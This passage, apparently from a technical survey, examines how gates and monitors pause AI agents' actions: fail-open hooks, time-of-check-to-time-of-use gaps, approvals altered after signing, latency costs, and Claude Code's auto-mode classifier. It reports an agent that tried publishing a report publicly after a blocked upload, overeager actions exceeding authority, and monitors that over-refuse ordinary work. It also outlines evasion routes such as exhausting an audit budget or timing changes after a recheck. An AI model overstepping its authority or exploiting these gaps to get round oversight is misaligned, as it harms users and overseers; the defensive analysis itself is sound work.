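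The requests also came one at a time, with no timeouts or crashes, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the other conditions fail. A script chose the actions, so nothing could try another route after a refusal. Ferrando also connected a small language model to the same Reelay monitor, and the gate worked as intended, but he ran it only once on each of four scenarios. The experiment shows that two different monitors can share a gate, and that each can catch what doesn't appear in the other's input. A classifier used as one of the monitors would have its own error rate, which the proof assumes is zero.

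### Refusals that don't stop the action

Suppose a Claude Code hook checks each shell command against a list of protected buckets, and the server that holds the list is slow when the agent tries to run a deletion command. The hook reaches its time limit and Claude Code cancels it. By default, the command then goes on to the product's normal permission checks, as it would if the hook had found no problem. Those checks may still stop the deletion, but Anthropic tells users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a command.

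By default, the action also continues if a hook crashes or can't start because someone mistyped its path. The same happens if a hook script ends with exit code 1, the usual way for a Unix program to report failure, unless its output contains a valid refusal. To block the call, a script can exit with code 2, or exit normally and print a refusal in the format Claude Code expects. Since version 2.1.295, users can set the "onFailure" field to "block" so that a crash or timeout blocks the call.

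On Windows, the default can change even if nobody edits the hook. Some failed hooks block the call when Git Bash, a command-line program, is absent, but stop blocking it once Git Bash is installed. Installing it after testing the gate could therefore change how the gate behaves, which is a good reason to set the field explicitly.

The timeout can also apply to the action itself. In Khan's tests on LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework, where the surrounding program set the time limit, an action could still take effect after the caller had received a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the work had finished. The OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow its own time limit on tools it couldn't interrupt, which may annoy developers but is better than a limit that doesn't work.

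### What fail-open and fail-closed cost

When the monitor gives no usable answer, a gate that fails open lets the action through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Ferrando's proof relies on a gate that fails closed, but an operator may have reasons to choose one that fails open.

An agent that acts every 6 seconds around the clock takes 14,400 actions a day. If its monitor fails to answer one request in a thousand, a fail-closed gate stops about 14 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, while a fail-open gate lets the same 14 through unchecked. If one action in a hundred is unsafe, the fail-open gate lets through about one unchecked unsafe action a week. Failing open is probably worth that risk for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but probably not for one that deletes invoices.

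The estimate assumes that failures are independent of what the agent is doing. If a very long command can make the monitor time out, whoever writes the command can choose when the gate fails, and the weekly average is no longer very reassuring.

A checker's failure also tends to block many actions at once. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts a language model in the path of every tool call, losing that model stops all tool calls across the system until it recovers. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, can send each requested change to an outside checker, called an admission webhook, before accepting it. By default, Kubernetes rejects the change if the webhook fails to respond. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes an even worse case, in which two webhooks check each other's programs and both go down. Neither can start again, because each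 must first be checked by the other.

For webhooks that modify requests, the Kubernetes guide recommends failing open and checking the final result with a separate validating webhook. This keeps the system running when the modifying webhook fails, and the rule is still enforced as long as the validating webhook fails closed.

With robots, refusing every action can itself be dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a framework that fails closed by default, and notes that this may cause failures in time-critical operations. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes failing closed for ordinary tasks but approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. Similarly, a software agent could be allowed to list storage buckets during an outage but not delete them.

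### What to do with a refused attempt

When the gate refuses a deletion, the audit record should still keep the attempt, which may be the only sign that the agent misunderstood its instructions or followed someone else's. But the attempt must not count as a completed effect. If the agent with the $100 limit asks to send $500 and the gate refuses, the agent has still spent nothing. A gate that added the $500 to the agent's spending total would refuse a valid transfer of $50 an hour later.

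The fail-stop monitor from the storage example has a more extreme version of the same problem, since it refuses everything after one unapproved request. Ferrando's alternative, a gate that checks each request against what has actually happened, can still allow requests after refusing one. In his experiment, it refused a secret report and later allowed a public one.

Refusing everything after one violation can still be sensible if the operator wants to end the task then, for example because the attempt suggests that an attacker controls the agent. Ferrando suggests limiting such a monitor to that task. Resetting the monitor after each refusal is riskier because it can erase history that still matters. If a user has withdrawn the agent's access, a reset could delete the record of the withdrawal, and the gate would allow the next request.

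The two kinds of history are hard to separate completely. In the experiment, Reelay counted refused attempts as steps, so if an agent made six refused requests after an approval, the approval would be too old for the seventh request. Ferrando's proof permits this because the refusal is safe, but an engineer might be puzzled when a valid approval expired within seconds.

Refused attempts are also useful for deciding when to call a person. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions in place of the user, became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after a refusal, the model receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and asks the user to step in, or ends the process if no user is present. *GuardianAgentBench*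 (2026) describes a similar gate that allows a set number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

The limit on retries matters because real checks make mistakes, so each reworded attempt gives an agent another chance to get an unsafe action through. The check in Ferrando's proof is perfect and would block unsafe actions however many times the agent tried. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a second attempt that strayed far from the first. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

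The agent also has to learn that the gate refused its request. Otherwise, as *Kairos* points out, it may carry on as if the action had taken effect and tell the engineer that a bucket is gone when it isn't.

Even an agent that responds well to refusals may leave a task half done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that blocking unsafe actions one by one doesn't ensure that the whole task ends safely. In one of Ferrando's runs with a language model, the gate allowed the repair and then refused the report because it contained a secret. Both decisions were correct, but they left the system changed and the change unreported. If an operator needs both steps or neither, the gate would have to check the report before allowing the repair.

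## Checks that are out of date by the time the action runs

Even a gate that handles an agent's actions one at a time can release an action that has become wrong, because other people and programs can change things while the action waits. Suppose the engineer in the storage example lets the agent delete a bucket only if nobody has used it for a year. At 10:00 the agent finds that nobody has used "invoices-2023" for fourteen months and asks for permission to delete it. The gate holds the deletion. At 10:25 an auditor saves her notes in the bucket. At 10:40 the engineer comes out of a meeting, reads the agent's request and approves it, and the bucket is deleted along with the auditor's notes.

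The check was correct when the agent made it, and there was no attack. The 40 minutes between the check and the deletion are the check-to-use gap. Security engineers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). The check-to-use gap ends when an unsafe effect occurs, which is when the response lag begins.

Inline interception can't remove this gap, because the pause itself is part of it:

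G = p + c + w + r

Here p is the time the model spends planning after it reads the facts, c is the time the monitor takes, w is the wait for a person, and r is the time needed to release the action. Without the approval step, the agent would have deleted the bucket a few seconds after 10:00, and the auditor would have saved her notes somewhere else.

If other people change the relevant facts at random, at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one change during a gap of length G is 1 − e^(−λG). For a busier bucket that somebody changes once every ten hours on average, the chance is about 6% for a 40-minute gap and about 0.006% for a two-second gap.

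Real systems are less regular than that. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) used five simulators of self-adjusting systems, such as a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They kept each proposed action fixed and judged it again under later conditions. After eight simulator steps, 3.4% to 24.7% of the approvals that had been correct had become wrong, depending on the simulator.

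In a simulated online marketplace, the share of verdicts that changed in either direction rose from 16.5% after a one-step delay to 32.7% after eight steps. In two other simulators, it was already near 48% after one step and hardly changed with longer delays. An operator of a system like those two would gain little by shortening the approval wait from eight steps to one.

The gap can also last for months. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, groups it with other permissions that software checks once and then trusts indefinitely, such as a tool description that a program validates only when it first connects. Only two of the 39 papers in that survey study the check-to-use gap directly.

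### Making two tool calls into one

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of those two papers, covers agents that call ordinary tools. Lilienthal and Hong took the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls from AgentDojo, an existing set of test tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office software. They labelled each task by hand, counting it as vulnerable if an early call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. They found 56 vulnerable tasks, but the label applies whether or not the data ever changes, so the count measures how common the pattern is and not how often it does harm.

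They then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. In prompt rewriting, a language model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, which is the "3% decrease" in the paper's abstract (two tasks out of 66). The original requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.

State-integrity monitoring tries to detect the pattern. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and labels the pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then follows the agent's calls, halts any call that would complete such a pair, and alerts the user. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the misses to the monitor using only the tool descriptions. They had also considered the user's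 request and the agent's plan when they labelled the tasks.

The third defence, tool fusing, replaces a risky pair of tools with a single tool. In the storage example, "look up the last use" and "delete" would become "delete if unused for a year". The model calls this tool once, and ordinary software does the check and the deletion without waiting for the model to read the first result and write a second call. In the chat tasks, fusing cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

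Although the agent calls the fused tool as one operation, another program could still change the bucket in the 0.07 seconds between the check and the deletion, unless the storage service carries out both as a single step. Fusing also requires a condition that code can test. "Unused for a year" is easy to program, but "probably not important to anyone" isn't, and an agent that has to judge importance needs the model between the two steps.

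With all three defences together, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This result is less convincing than the shorter gap, because over 66 tasks it is a fall from only about eight to about five. It's also unclear why only 12% of the executed trajectories counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did.

### Web pages that change before the click

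A browser agent can have the same problem within a single action. It reads the page, the model typically spends 5 to 15 seconds deciding, and then the software clicks. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. If the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent reads the page and the "buy" button hasn't moved, the agent may buy the ticket anyway.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on this case and others. They built nine pages that change on a schedule and added five cases on real sites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, which click on named parts of the page instead of screen positions, coped when the layout shifted but failed when a price or stock level changed or a one-time code expired.

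The results show that these agents lacked protection, but they don't measure how often a browser agent buys the wrong thing. The constructed pages were designed to change at a bad moment, and some of the failures on real sites were mild, such as reporting a share price a few seconds old.

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence. While the model is deciding, the browser records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. Immediately before the click, the software checks that record and, if it finds a relevant change, cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each case ten times. The agent took a wrong action in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect.

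The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each round of the agent's loop. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, with page changes timed to fall near that gap, two changes got through in one test and three in the other.

This defence probably causes unnecessary stops. Many sites refresh their adverts constantly, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such harmless changes can trigger it. They counted wrong actions but didn't report how many tasks the protected agent still finished. On a page where a price updates every few seconds, an agent that needs ten seconds to decide might never get to act.

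### When the action changes after the approval

In all these cases the facts changed after the check, but the action can change too. For example, the engineer might approve the deletion of "invoices-2023", but somebody could then change the bucket's name to "invoices-2024" in the saved data that the framework reads when it resumes the paused run. The framework would then delete the wrong bucket, even if the approval was only a second old.

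In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products in actual use, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the effect that ran, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. These cases suggest that a faster check would address only part of the problem, though published advisories aren't a random sample of failures.

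Effect binding ties an approval to the exact operation that runs. It is one of seven properties that Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill think an approval pause should have (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). They audited ten runtimes (the software that runs an agent, such as a framework) for six of these properties. They ran small test programs on nine, with a stand-in for the model so that its choices couldn't affect the results, and judged the tenth, OpenClaw, from its code. One of the nine, smolagents, had no built-in approval step.

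| Property | What it requires | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent can't produce the approval itself | Not measured; most runtimes run the approval code in the agent's own process |
| Effect binding | Only the approved operation runs | Of 8 mechanisms, 3 passed, 1 passed in part and 4 failed |
| Single use | An approval expires and works once | Of 7 mechanisms, 2 passed; in 5 an approval worked again after a return to an earlier saved state |
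| Trusted display | The approver reads the actual call, not the agent's account of it | Most runtimes leave the display to the developer |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can check who approved what | No runtime had one, judging by its code and documentation |
| Limited scope | A standing permission covers only what the user agreed to | Not audited |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't win approval by asking many times | None of the 7 mechanisms measured limited the requests |

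To pass the test for effect binding, a system had to stop anyone able to resume the paused run, and any later code in the same run, from changing what the agent then did. The OpenAI Agents SDK, the MCP software kit and AutoGen's approval step for running code passed. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one of CrewAI's approval steps failed. A failure doesn't mean that any stranger can alter an approved deletion. A company can remove much of the risk by resuming runs only from a service it trusts, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, but the developer has to know that this is necessary.

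A gateway built to demonstrate effect binding runs on a separate machine from the agent and holds the requested call. It writes the call in a standard form and calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes. The approver's phone signs a message that includes the digest. The gateway then runs its own stored copy, and if the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them. European payment rules similarly require that a customer's authentication code become invalid if the amount or the payee changes.

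In scripted tests with simulated approvers, changes made after approval always succeeded when the approval named only the session, and never succeeded when it went through the gateway.

Binding helps little if the approver misunderstood the action. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to act as approvers. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's own description of the action. When they read a display that the gateway generated from the actual call, they refused 98% of the harmful requests, but also 16% of the harmless ones, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

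### Comparing the remedies

A bound approval wouldn't have saved the auditor's notes, since the deletion that ran was the one the engineer approved. The out-of-date check was the one on the bucket's contents. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to handle data that changes after a check, using 16 database operations, including deleting unneeded files. In the scripted tests, a second program changed the data just before the action took effect. Some of these changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

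The simplest remedy is to repeat the check just before releasing the action. This worked well when changes arrived at random times, with never more than 0.2% of all actions unsafe. But when the second program made its change between the repeated check and the write, 45.5% were unsafe, the same share as with no check at all. Rechecking at release therefore gives little protection against someone who can time the change.

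A version condition removes the remaining gap. The database gives each record a number that goes up with every change, and the agent's software tells the database to delete the record only if the number is still, say, 17. The database compares the number and deletes the record in one step. Web servers and Kubernetes offer similar conditions. In the scripted tests, the version condition let no unsafe action through, but it also blocked the action after 80% of the harmless changes, because the number goes up whether or not a change matters. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of changes, so the percentage could be much higher or lower in a real system.

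The number has to come from the software's own log of what the agent read. When the researchers instead used the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions across three models led to an unsafe change. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had read, and a wrong number sometimes matched the record after the change.

Instead of a version, the request can carry the safety condition, such as "delete only if the last use was over a year ago". In the scripted tests, this let through no unsafe actions and blocked none of the harmless changes. But when Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, the condition check let all five through. The version check stopped three of them, so the cruder check has some value when the list of conditions is incomplete.

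The version check missed the other two because they changed a different record. In one, a new program began to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete. Adding the condition "and no program depends on it" to the deletion wasn't enough. When the two operations overlapped, the database deleted the file in all 100 trials because its check couldn't yet include the new program. The fix was a lock that each operation must hold while it runs, which makes the other wait. With the lock, none of the 100 deletions went wrong, and the median deletion time rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. An operator should take such a lock after the engineer approves the action, because otherwise everyone else would have to wait the full 40 minutes for that approval.

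Applied to the auditor's notes, the remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Would it have saved the notes? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck at release | Yes | A change can fall between the recheck and the deletion |
| Fused tool | Yes, if the agent calls it after the approval | The same, unless the storage service does both steps as one |
| Version condition | Yes | A harmless change also stops the deletion |
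| Safety condition inside the deletion | Yes | The condition may leave out a fact that matters |
| Safety condition with a lock | Yes | A program that ignores the lock can still interfere |
| Bound approval | No | The bucket's contents can change, though the agent can't switch to another bucket |

Some of these work well together. If the engineer had approved deleting "invoices-2023" at version 17, the auditor's notes would have made the approval invalid. Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter rule, which requires the service carrying out the action to confirm at that moment that the permission is still active and covers this exact effect, and that the facts behind it still hold.

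When such a condition fails, the agent's next step depends partly on what it learns from the refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small models in cases where no second attempt was safe. The models tried again 48.2% of the time after a notice that the version had changed, sent with a possibly outdated copy of the data, but only 1.6% of the time after a notice that named the failed condition and gave its current value. The database would have blocked these attempts, but each one could mean another request for the engineer.

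Some services don't accept conditions, and a browser agent can't attach one to a click. In these cases, an operator can give the approval an expiry time. Shraga and colleagues calculate it by dividing the gap between the current value and the limit by the recent rate of change. If a ticket costs $500, the limit is $600 and the price has been changing by about $10 a step, the approval lasts ten steps. In their simulators, where all approvals were correct at first, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong after eight steps without expiry times, compared with between 0% and 1.8% with them.

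Performance was compared only in the sensor network simulator, where this method did not reduce it, while a fixed deadline for every approval noticeably reduced it. But the calculation assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, so if the ticket price jumps from $500 to $700 in a single step, the approval will still look valid.

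## What pausing costs in delay and wrong refusals

Repeating a check just before an action runs can take a few milliseconds, while waiting for the engineer in the storage example took 40 minutes. Most inline checks take between these two times. A check that can refuse actions will also sometimes refuse a safe one.

It helps to separate three costs. The first is machinery: software has to catch the call, pass it to a monitor and wait, even if the monitor answers at once. Then the check itself takes time, from microseconds for a simple rule to several seconds for a language model, and longer for a person. Finally, a wrong refusal makes the agent look for another way to do something it should have been allowed to do, or interrupts a person. For a task of n actions, nearly all of them safe, the added time is roughly

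T = n × (m + q × c + f × b)

Here m is the time the pausing machinery adds to each action, q is the share of actions that get a slow check, c is how long that check takes, f is the share of actions wrongly refused, and b is the time lost to each wrong refusal.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions and the pausing machinery adds 10 milliseconds to each. A language model checks one action in ten, taking 3 seconds each time, and one action in 250 is wrongly refused, which adds 30 seconds. Over the whole task, the machinery adds 5 seconds, the model adds 150 seconds and the wrong refusals add 60 seconds. Halving the machinery time would cut the total delay by about 1%.

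The formula leaves out money. It also leaves out annoyance, which may matter more, since annoyed users switch checks off.

### The machinery

Ferrando timed his AgenticRV package using monitors that return an answer immediately. A single-step LangGraph graph took 0.223 ms to run by itself, 0.919 ms with the package's proxy, and 1.333 ms with the proxy and one monitor.

That is an increase of 498%, which is large mainly because the graph did almost nothing. A step in a real agent often includes a call to a language model, and if the model takes three seconds, the extra 1.1 ms adds 0.04%. Ferrando warns that his percentages don't carry over to workflows in which the model or the network takes most of the time. The figure in milliseconds is more useful, although he measured it on one Apple computer, with the monitors running inside the agent's own process and no other work running at the same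 time.

Additional monitors add less delay than the first. At a wrapped tool, the first monitor added 0.276 ms, and each of the next seven added about 0.085 ms on average. Delay also depends on how much data a monitor reads. With a 256-kilobyte payload, passing on only the header added 0.13 ms, while computing a digest of the whole payload added 0.75 ms.

A monitor that runs as a separate service takes longer to reach. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that works with 14 agent frameworks. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 ms, including the round trip to the checking service. The delay was at most 14.7 ms for 95% of calls and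 at most 23.1 ms for 99%.

Nian and colleagues say a typical model call takes 1 to 30 seconds. Even a 23.1 ms delay would add about 2% to a one-second call. The timings presumably don't include any wait for a human decision.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but attacks that researchers pick by hand are a poor guide to what a real attacker would try. It wrongly blocked six of 500 benign calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 safe calls has about a 70% chance of at least one wrong refusal, if errors are independent. A check that adds almost no delay can still interrupt the agent often.

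### When a language model does the checking

A single tool call can set off thousands of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A monitor that pauses system calls therefore has to make far more decisions than one that pauses tool calls. Joos and Pradel (2026) built such a monitor for coding agents in *AgentBouncer*. When they tested it on real software bugs, it made 28,167 decisions in an average task.

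A language model took 3.3 seconds to decide whether to allow a request. Using the model for every decision would have added 25.5 hours and $13 to a task that the agent normally finishes in a minute. AgentBouncer avoids nearly all of this by using a fixed profile for 96.7% of decisions, such as whether to run a trusted system program, and reusing verdicts from earlier in the task for another 3.3%. That leaves about eight decisions per task for the model, which judges whether each request is safe and necessary for the task.

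Even so, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. The model's decisions account for about 25 of the extra seconds. If the monitoring machinery caused the rest, it added less than 1 ms to each of 28,000 system calls. Joos and Pradel consider the delay acceptable for agents that work on complex tasks without a person constantly waiting for them. That seems right for an overnight run, but the delay might not be acceptable to someone watching the screen.

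An earlier system, *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), monitors agents that operate a whole computer. It uses 16 probes in the operating system to trace programs, files and network connections. When a probe detects a sensitive operation, AgentSentinel suspends the process responsible and audits it. It tries fixed rules first, then stored verdicts, and finally a language model that receives a summary of the task and the chain of events behind the operation. AgentSentinel then resumes the process or kills it.

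In a test with 60 tasks, the rules settled 56% of 4,990 events, stored verdicts settled 14% and the model settled 30%, or 2.8 model queries per tool use. Hu and colleagues don't report the delay in seconds because varying network speeds made their timings unreliable. If each query took 3.3 seconds, as in AgentBouncer, the queries would have added about 80 seconds per task, but this is a guess because the 3.3-second figure comes from a different model.

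AgentSentinel gave each process an audit budget of 110 seconds, slightly less than the time the agent would wait for a tool. Once a process had used up its budget, AgentSentinel stopped holding it and only logged what it did. This keeps slow tools from timing out, but a harmful program could get past the checks by keeping the auditor busy for long enough.

Hu and colleagues counted the defence as successful in 79.6% of tasks on average. The success rate depended heavily on which model ran the agent and did the auditing, from 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also report average error rates of 10.8% and 4.2%, but it's unclear which is the rate of wrong refusals because their table of definitions and their discussion use "false positive" in opposite senses.

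Joos and Pradel later ran AgentSentinel against 340 attacks of their own, with a newer model. When there was no attack, AgentSentinel made tasks take 356% longer, adding about three and a half minutes to each. The attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time. In 24 cases, the full harm occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process. In one of these, a tool secretly deleted a system password file. The auditor correctly flagged the deletion, but the file was already gone.

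Their explanation is that AgentSentinel audits an event after it has occurred, so suspending the process stops its next operation but can't stop the one that triggered the audit. Hu and colleagues describe AgentSentinel as halting sensitive operations until the audit is complete, so an operator relying on that description would have expected the file to survive. For that deletion, at least, AgentSentinel was an out-of-band monitor that delayed the agent as much as a pause would, without preventing the deletion.

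### What a wrong refusal does to the work

Joos and Pradel also measured how much each defence interfered with normal work. They ran the agent on 85 bug-fixing tasks without any attack and counted the tool calls that failed because of the defence. The last column of the table comes from the 340 attacks.

| Defence | Safe tool calls that failed because of it | Tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
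|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 25.9% | 63.5% | 28.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (a safety classifier) on each tool call | 71.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| AgentSentinel | 2.5% | 76.5% | 33.8% |
| AgentBouncer | 0.25% | 72.9% | 10.6% |

Llama Guard stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but it did so by refusing most of the agent's work, and three quarters of its runs ended without any proposed fix. AgentSpec added hardly any delay. Its main problem was a rule that blocked every use of Python, which coding agents constantly need to run tests.

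The last two rows differ in what happens after a wrong refusal. AgentBouncer wrongly refused something in 3.4% of safe tool calls, slightly more often than AgentSentinel did, but it refuses only a single system call, while AgentSentinel kills the process. For example, the command that lists files looks up the owners' names in a system file. If AgentBouncer refuses that lookup, the command prints the owners' ID numbers instead and carries on. In the formula, f was about the same for the two systems, but b was often close to zero for AgentBouncer.

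With only 85 tasks, a difference of a few percentage points in the "tasks solved" column could easily be due to chance, and there is no reason to think that AgentSentinel makes an agent better at fixing bugs. Joos and Pradel designed AgentBouncer themselves and had to adapt some of the competing systems to work with their agent, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking.

A wrong refusal does the most harm when the same mistake blocks every alternative. One of Hu and colleagues' agents had to extract text from a PDF and needed extra software. The auditor, running on GPT-4o, refused the installation because it would modify the system. The agent then tried to download the source code and build the program itself, but the auditor refused that for the same reason, and the agent gave up.

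### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode has to replace the user's approval on everyday tasks, where wrong refusals would quickly annoy people. Anthropic keeps the delay down by sorting actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a model check. So do actions that match the user's own permission rules. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command.
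- Edits to files inside the project also run without a model check, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Everything else waits for the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design) answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Actions it doesn't flag then run. For a flagged action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer decides whether the action runs. Most actions wait only for the single token. Reasoning takes longer, but the software can reuse nearly all the work of reading the input. Anthropic hasn't published the delay in seconds.

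The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Leaving out the user's messages as well as these two produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly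 asked for.

Anthropic tested the two stages on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had been overeager (trying to help, but exceeding its authority), and on invented attempts to leak data:

| | Safe actions refused (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
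| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the fast stage flagged, so it can reduce wrong refusals but can't catch unsafe actions that the fast stage missed. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe and the table's rates for real actions hold. In 10,000 actions, the reasoning stage would prevent about 810 wrong refusals and let about one more unsafe action through. That is a good trade for most programming, but an operator may prefer the 810 refusals if the extra unsafe action could delete a production database.

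The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. That is consistent with a true rate from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

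### How small error rates add up

At a wrong-refusal rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 safe actions will have two of them refused on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.996^500, or about 87%. With the fast stage alone, the average would be more than 42.

Two wrong refusals in 500 actions are tolerable if the agent can recover. Anthropic says that after a wrong refusal in auto mode, the agent usually needs only one retry. If each wrong refusal ended the session instead, most 500-action sessions would fail.

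Many sessions are probably much shorter. Anthropic's August 2026 post reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 safe actions would have a 10% chance of a wrong refusal. The comparison is rough because some of Gusto's refusals must have been correct, but it suggests that the 87% applies to long autonomous runs rather than typical sessions.

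The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. If they were, the chance that any three given safe actions would all be wrongly refused would be about 1 in 16 million, so three wrong refusals in a row, enough to make auto mode call the user, would almost never happen. In practice, an agent often responds to a refusal by trying something similar, as the agent with the PDF did, and the classifier is then likely to repeat its mistake. Long sessions may therefore go without a wrong refusal more often than the formula predicts, but have several in a row when one does occur.

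The August post gives no newer rate of wrong refusals on ordinary work, but it does report fewer missed attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

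These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the fall to 7% doesn't mean the 17% for overeager actions has improved. The stricter classifier may also refuse more safe actions, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell without a new figure.

### When the check is a person

When a user has to approve each action, c in the formula is large. Answering 200 prompts at five seconds each takes the user almost 17 minutes, and the agent also waits whenever the user is away from the screen.

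Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts, and the August post gives 97%. The high rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 97% if 97% of the prompts were for safe commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though a plan probably gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

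A controlled study gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with too many prompts. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved, and allowed 6 that testers refused.

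The testers also became less attentive, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study may underestimate careful users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have hurt them, and somebody guarding a production database might read more closely. Anthropic also had a product to promote. The study reports only how many dangerous commands each side caught, and a classifier that refused everything would have caught them all. Even if people caught three times the share of dangerous commands in real work, they would still miss more than half.

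Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model did the grading and because users chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Asking a person to approve an action protects very little if nobody reads the request, even though people usually argue that a human decision is the strongest safeguard available. The check is still fully inline, so it delays the agent, but the answer is almost always "yes" whatever the command is.

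Too many permission prompts also lead people to turn some or all of them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules covered a whole programming language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. For those users, the delay and interruptions of manual approval had become a safety problem because they chose to have no check at all instead.

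Human approval still has some value. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people pay more attention when prompts are rare, although even 17% is a poor result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer who gets one such request a day has a reasonable chance of reading it properly, but she'll probably just approve it if it's her fifty-first prompt of the afternoon.

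## The work of connecting a monitor to an agent

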